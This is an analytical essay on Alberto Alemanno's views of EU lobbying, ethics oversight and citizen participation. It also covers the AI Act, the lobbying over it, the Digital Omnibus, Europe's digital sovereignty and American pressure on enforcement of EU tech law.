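In December 2022 Belgian police arrested Eva Kaili, a vice-president of the European Parliament, and Pier Antonio Panzeri, a former member, and seized about €1.5 million in cash. Prosecutors suspected that Qatar and Morocco had paid for favourable treatment in the Parliament. Both countries and Kaili denied it. Panzeri admitted his part and agreed to cooperate. The NGO he ran, Fight Impunity, had never joined the Transparency Register.

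Alemanno said at the time that the affair had exposed the inconvenient truth that money could buy influence in the EU. He had long wanted an ethics body independent of the institutions it supervised. Parliament had asked for one in 2021, in a resolution steered by the German Green Daniel Freund. The body it proposed would have had nine members, including former judges and ombudsmen, and the power to open investigations.

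In May 2024, eight EU institutions and advisory bodies agreed to set up a much weaker body. Each participant appoints one member, and five independent experts attend as observers. Its job is to write common minimum standards on matters such as gifts, outside jobs and meetings with lobbyists. It can't investigate or punish individuals. If another former Commission president took a job at a bank, as Barroso did, the Commission would still decide what to do about it.

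HEC Paris says Alemanno designed an "independent" ethics body but cites no text of his to support this. Neither "designed" nor "independent" fits the 2024 agreement very well, because the Commission wrote the proposal and the institutions negotiated it among themselves.

The European People's Party, the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, opposed even this version. Its members argued that an outside panel could override the presumption of innocence and interfere with elected politicians, who answer to voters and the courts. They also pointed out that bribery was already a crime. The last point is a good one, because it took police to find the cash, and an ethics committee could not have searched anyone's flat. But ethics rules can deal with conduct that is legal or hard to prosecute, such as undeclared trips or a well-timed job offer. The group kept resisting after the agreement,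 and a year later the body had still not started work.

### Are NGOs lobbyists too?

Fight Impunity's part in Qatargate strengthened an old complaint that the people who denounce lobbying also do it. *NGOs and Lobbying* (2025), from the right-wing Patriots for Europe's PFE Foundation, describes the criticism, known as "elite capture", that well-funded Brussels NGOs enjoy privileged access and crowd out smaller groups. Delano's *Over €7bn granted to NGOs without any real transparency* quotes the EU auditors' 2025 finding that two grants in their sample, both from the EU's environment programme, had financed work that included advocacy with policymakers. The grants broke no disclosure rule, but the auditors wanted more openness. Transparency International EU's *ECA report* replied that the auditors had found no undue lobbying and had examined NGOs but not other recipients of EU money.

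The complaint does little damage to Alemanno's theory, since he accepts that NGOs lobby and wants more of them to do it well. The Good Lobby's own practice is more awkward for him. In an older register entry, reproduced in LobbyFacts' *The Good Lobby for The Public Interest*, the organisation stated "We do not lobby ourselves" but listed reform of the Transparency Register among its aims. It reported lobbying costs of €9,999 for 2020. LobbyFacts warns that a figure below €10,000 may not be plausible for an organisation with accredited lobbyists, and Alemanno had held a Parliament pass from August 2018 to August 2019. The sum is tiny beside a large company's lobbying costs, but a transparency campaigner would query such an entry if another organisation had filed it.

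Unlike companies, NGOs and other registrants that represent no commercial interests must name their main sources of funding and declare large contributions, as Transparency International EU's *Setting the record straight* (2025) explains. People who distrust an NGO can therefore at least find out who its main funders are.

### Consultations and citizens chosen by lot

Anyone can reply to the Commission's public consultations, but people with time, expertise or a strong interest are the most likely to do so. When the Commission asked in 2018 whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year, it received 4.6 million answers, about 70% of them from Germany. Most respondents to consultations on technical laws are organisations. More generally, the 2025 Tracker report says that businesses often use participation and freedom-of-information schemes more than citizens do.

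The EU treaty requires the EU's institutions to give citizens equal attention. In "Levelling the EU Participatory Playing Field", a 2020 article in the European Law Journal, Alemanno argues that inviting everyone to take part doesn't satisfy this principle if the same groups always respond, and that the institutions must actively help those who don't take part. The Commission could, for example, seek out the people a law would affect and explain the options in plain language. It would then have to decide whose absence matters, which is a political choice.

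In his 2022 study for the European Parliament, he goes further and proposes a permanent body of randomly selected citizens to advise on some of the proposals that come from the EU institutions or from existing channels such as petitions and citizens' initiatives. A citizens' initiative lets a million people ask the Commission for a law, but the Commission doesn't have to propose one. Random selection answers Aubin's objection better than citizen lobbying does, because nobody needs contacts or a campaign plan to be invited, and organisers can balance the group by age, education and nationality.

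The lottery doesn't remove every advantage. People can decline the invitation, and those who accept tend to be more interested in politics. Whoever chooses the question and the expert speakers also has a good deal of influence over the answer, so lobbyists would have reason to lobby the organisers. If the citizens only advise, the Commission can ignore them, as it ignored the Ombudsman over Barroso.

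In 2023 the Commission tried the method on technology, asking about 150 randomly chosen people to make recommendations on virtual worlds, the immersive online spaces that companies were then promoting as the metaverse. Alemanno himself has written little about using it for technology policy, and none of his works on participation that HEC Paris lists is about that subject.

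## What does he say about Big Tech and the regulation of AI?

Alemanno thinks the EU has laws that could restrain the big technology companies but is afraid to enforce them because Europe depends on those companies. He set out this position in an essay and a podcast interview in November 2026. He left little public record of his views on the AI Act while the EU was negotiating it between 2021 and 2024, though the lobbying of those years is directly relevant to his argument.

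### How the AI Act sorts risks

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI. A city may not, for example, score residents on their social behaviour and treat low scorers badly in an unrelated matter. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, in areas such as employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will have to control its risks, check the training data for bias, keep records and let a person overrule the results.

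For many everyday systems, the only duty is openness. For example, customers must be told that a shop's chatbot is a machine. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The developer of a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o must document it and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also look for and reduce large-scale dangers, such as help with making chemical weapons.

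In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Alemanno's journal, the IT law professor Martin Ebers questions whether all this is based on risk. He supports the risk-based approach in principle but objects that legislators weighed risks without weighing benefits, used little empirical evidence and fixed the risk categories in advance. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, is high-risk even if it discriminates less than the manager it replaced. Ebers thinks careful implementation could fix much of this. Alemanno likewise wants authorities to compare costs and benefits when they ban a product as a precaution.

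### Lobbying over the Act

Most of the evidence on who influenced the AI Act comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that investigates lobbying. Its researcher Bram Vranken starts his account in 2018, when the Commission appointed experts to write ethical guidelines for AI. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by the Dutch research group SOMO, which interviewed Vranken, reports that 37 of the 56 experts represented the tech industry. SOMO blames the panel's make-up for the Commission's decision to regulate AI like a product. Under that approach, private bodies, where industry has strong influence, write the technical standards that detail the law's requirements. Vranken says nobody had used standards for fundamental rights before. But the EU already regulated toys and lifts this way, and the Commission might have chosen the same model even with a different panel.

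The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes years of direct pressure from American companies, covert groups and tech-funded experts, followed by a late push from the US government. The trade news site PYMNTS reported that Corporate Europe Observatory had counted at least 565 meetings on the Act between members of the European Parliament and business interests.

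ChatGPT's release in late 2022 changed the debate, because the proposal had not covered general-purpose models. The heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft came to Europe to meet commissioners and national leaders. France, Germany and Italy then turned against binding rules for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blames the companies for this shift, and says 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry.

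American companies had European allies, though. Aleph Alpha, a German AI start-up, told its government that the law should cover only the applications of AI, not the models themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), drawing on papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, says the government took up this argument. Aleph Alpha's founder met the whole cabinet at a retreat in August 2023, and after a summit with industry that October the economy minister called for "innovation-friendly regulation". This is awkward for Alemanno, who wants Europe to build its own technology industry. If Europe succeeds, it will have more companies like Aleph Alpha, and their governments will have more reason to protect them from EU rules.

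SOMO says self-regulation prevailed in the deal of December 2023, but the lobbyists did not get everything, because the Act contains binding duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The dispute moved to a code of practice explaining how to comply. Fortune (2025) reported that lawmakers who had helped to write the Act feared the EU would weaken it under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl later concluded that Big Tech had enjoyed "structural advantages" in the drafting of the code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

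According to SOMO, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules in general, not just the AI Act. In the first half of that year, Big Tech met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, and AI was the most common subject. These figures are better evidence that the companies had access than that they changed the rules. They also come from a few connected sources, since SOMO relies on Vranken for most of its account of the AI Act, and SOMO and Vranken's organisation both campaign against corporate influence.

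### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. The European Parliament's *A Digital Omnibus* describes two proposals, one amending laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity and the other amending the AI Act. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explained, the Commission wanted to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems until technical standards and other support were ready, but by no more than 16 months.

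The AI part of the Digital Omnibus became law on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it delays the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for uses such as recruitment, which were due to start in August 2026, will now start on 2 December 2027. Duties for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, will start on 2 August 2028. The amendment also bans "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people, from 2 December 2026.

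Alemanno was among those who called the Digital Omnibus a constitutional shift, according to Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2025). An article in Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, had raised a similar worry a week before the Commission published the package. It noted that more than half of the Commission's proposals for 2026 were omnibuses, and warned that using them so heavily could change how the EU makes law without an open decision to do so.

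A year later Alemanno argued, on more economic grounds, that loosening rules does not give Europe its own cloud services or AI models, just as regulating foreign providers does not make Europe independent of them. The Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, similarly questioned why European companies would gain most from lighter rules when foreign ones dominate the market. It also thought the Commission should have assessed the effects and consulted the public first.

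The changes to the AI Act were only partly deregulation. The EU kept the high-risk duties and lengthened the list of bans. But it also delayed those duties, which matters to a job applicant rejected by a faulty recruitment system in early 2027.

### The case that the Act burdens Europe

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI company Mistral, had asked for a longer delay of two years. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, had already cited the Act as an example of over-regulation in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. SOMO objects that Draghi heard from several large tech companies and only one consumer organisation.

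Vittorio Colao, a former head of Vodafone, called the Act too complex at an event in Turin, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Vittorio Colao on AI and copyright*. He supports the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, so he isn't hostile to regulation in general.

Critics like these have a serious argument against Alemanno. A company with a billion users can spread the cost of lawyers and documentation over far more customers than a start-up with twenty staff can, so the AI Act could strengthen the American companies whose power worries him. The size of the effect is much less certain. In 2021, well before legislators had settled the text, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with funding from Big Tech, estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. Its parent organisation, the Information Technology and Innovation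 Foundation, told SOMO that funders do not determine its conclusions and that critics should address the analysis.

### Chokepoints and coalitions

Alemanno uses "digital sovereignty" to mean the capacity to choose one's technological dependencies and shape their terms. He thinks Europe has little of it. American providers hold around 70% of Europe's cloud market and European ones 15%. In 2025, 13 of the 20 countries then using the euro relied entirely on international card schemes, mainly Visa and Mastercard. Companies outside Europe develop and host most of the advanced AI models that Europeans use.

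He argues that a foreign government can turn this dependence into political pressure. Some judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court have lost their bank cards and online accounts because of American sanctions, and the court is switching from Microsoft Office to European open-source software. An Italian bank, Banca Etica, refused an account to Francesca Albanese, a UN expert under US sanctions. Italian law did not require the refusal, but the bank feared that Washington would penalise it too. Alemanno warns that the next target could be a ministry, a hospital network or a whole country. His examples show that sanctions can reach individuals in Europe through private companies, but they are weaker evidence of how likely a whole country is to be cut off, because that would cost those companies far more.

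He considers three routes and rejects self-sufficiency, because no bloc can produce everything from advanced chips to critical minerals. He would have Europe combine the other two by developing chokepoints, meaning goods that others need and can hardly get elsewhere, and forming coalitions with countries in a similar position.

His main example of a chokepoint is ASML, the Dutch company whose lithography machines print the patterns on advanced chips. He also cites a February 2026 study by the Jacques Delors Institute, which found 41 products for which China gets more than 80% of its imports from the EU, and 67 for which the United States does. An import share shows where a country buys now, but not whether it could buy elsewhere or make the product itself. ASML is also less of a European asset than it looks, because its machines contain American technology and Washington has pressed the Dutch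 government to restrict their sale to China. Its chief executive also signed the 2025 call for a pause to the AI Act.

Alemanno wants Europe to form coalitions with Canada, Japan and South Korea, which he says face the same difficulties. Members would write common standards for AI and data, buy technology together and protect each other against politically motivated cut-offs. These countries mostly rely on the same American cloud and AI companies as Europe, so a coalition would give its members more bargaining power as customers but would not by itself supply an alternative. South Korea's memory chips are a valuable exception. Alemanno thinks the main obstacle is within Europe, where national governments negotiate and invest separately.

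### Has American pressure weakened enforcement?

In the interview, published on 30 November 2026, the HEC Paris professor said that Donald Trump's return to the White House had an immediate "chilling effect" on the Commission departments that enforce digital law. He said Trump's return coincided with the entry into force of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of the largest platforms. The dates don't quite match, since the EU enacted both laws in 2022 and their main duties applied by March 2024, ten months before Trump took office.

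Trump's return coincided with the first big penalties. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, and that December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Alemanno accepts that there has been some enforcement. The fines were far below the legal maximum, which is 10% of worldwide turnover for a first breach of the Digital Markets Act. But a low fine can have other explanations.

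An antitrust case about Google's advertising technology provides more direct evidence for his view. In September 2025 the Commission held back its decision after its trade commissioner raised objections, then fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later. American pressure seems to have delayed that decision without stopping it. Alemanno says the Commission is now tactically delaying another major Google decision, which could bring a record fine.

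He has weaker evidence for his claim that the EU's 2025 trade deal with the United States, reached at Turnberry in Scotland, acknowledged that regulators were holding back. The two sides promised in their joint statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal.

Alemanno thinks the US midterm elections of November 2026 weakened Trump and gave the EU an opening. He doubts that the EU will use its full powers, because "the dependence is too significant". He says even European alternatives, such as the new social network W Social, tend to need American technology to reach customers. He could imagine the EU acting against American tech companies, perhaps with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, if Washington tried economic coercion again or threatened Greenland. The instrument allows trade restrictions against a country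 that puts economic pressure on the EU.

He offered Brazil as a precedent, saying it had suspended X for 24 hours and was the only jurisdiction to have used such a "kill switch" against Big Tech. Both statements are wrong. A Brazilian Supreme Court judge suspended X on 30 August 2024 and lifted the suspension on 8 October, more than five weeks later. Alemanno may have been thinking of the 24 hours the judge gave X to name a legal representative in Brazil. Nigeria had already suspended the service, then called Twitter, for seven months from June 2021.

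The real episode is a mixed precedent for Europe. X did give in, naming a representative, blocking accounts and paying its fines, but it took more than a brief shock. The judge was also enforcing court orders that X had defied rather than retaliating against a foreign government. EU law provides a similar but narrow power. Under the Digital Services Act, a court can temporarily restrict access to a platform only as a last resort, when a persistent breach causes serious harm and involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

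### The reach of EU rules

Alemanno wants coalitions partly because he no longer expects the size of Europe's market to be enough to make other countries adopt EU rules. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named that process the Brussels Effect. Companies may apply EU rules everywhere because they find it cheaper than making a separate European product, or governments may copy EU law.

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, including foreign companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, although Meta refused. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, recalls that the EU's data protection law became a global standard in a similar way, by covering foreign companies and threatening large penalties. But for the AI Act to have a Brussels Effect, companies would also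 have to treat customers elsewhere the same way, since complying in Europe shows only that they want to sell there. That is more likely for a medical device with one worldwide design than for credit scoring, which companies adapt to each national market.

Among governments the results are mixed. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also puts extra duties on sensitive uses, but the United States has no comparable federal law. Zuleeg (2025), in *The Death of the Brussels Effect*, attributes the effect's decline to Europe's shrinking economic weight and its lag in new technologies, and expected American politics to end it. CER's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) places more responsibility on the EU, noting that it is still the world's largest importer of digital services. It is too early to judge the AI Act, because most of its high-risk duties do not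 apply even in Europe before December 2027.

### Anti-AI parties

In the same interview, Alemanno forecast that anti-AI parties will emerge, combining worries about jobs, the environment and "cognitive autonomy", roughly people's ability to think for themselves. Voters with those worries have little else in common. A translator losing work to AI and a villager fighting a data centre may disagree about taxes, immigration and most other issues on which parties must take positions.

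Europe's Pirate parties, which grew out of anger over copyright and surveillance, are a discouraging precedent. They entered the European Parliament in 2009 and have never held more than four seats there at once. The Greens began with a similarly narrow base but lasted, partly because they developed policies on other issues. AI affects many more people than file-sharing did, so a new party could draw on more voters, but the established parties would also have a stronger reason to take up the issue first.
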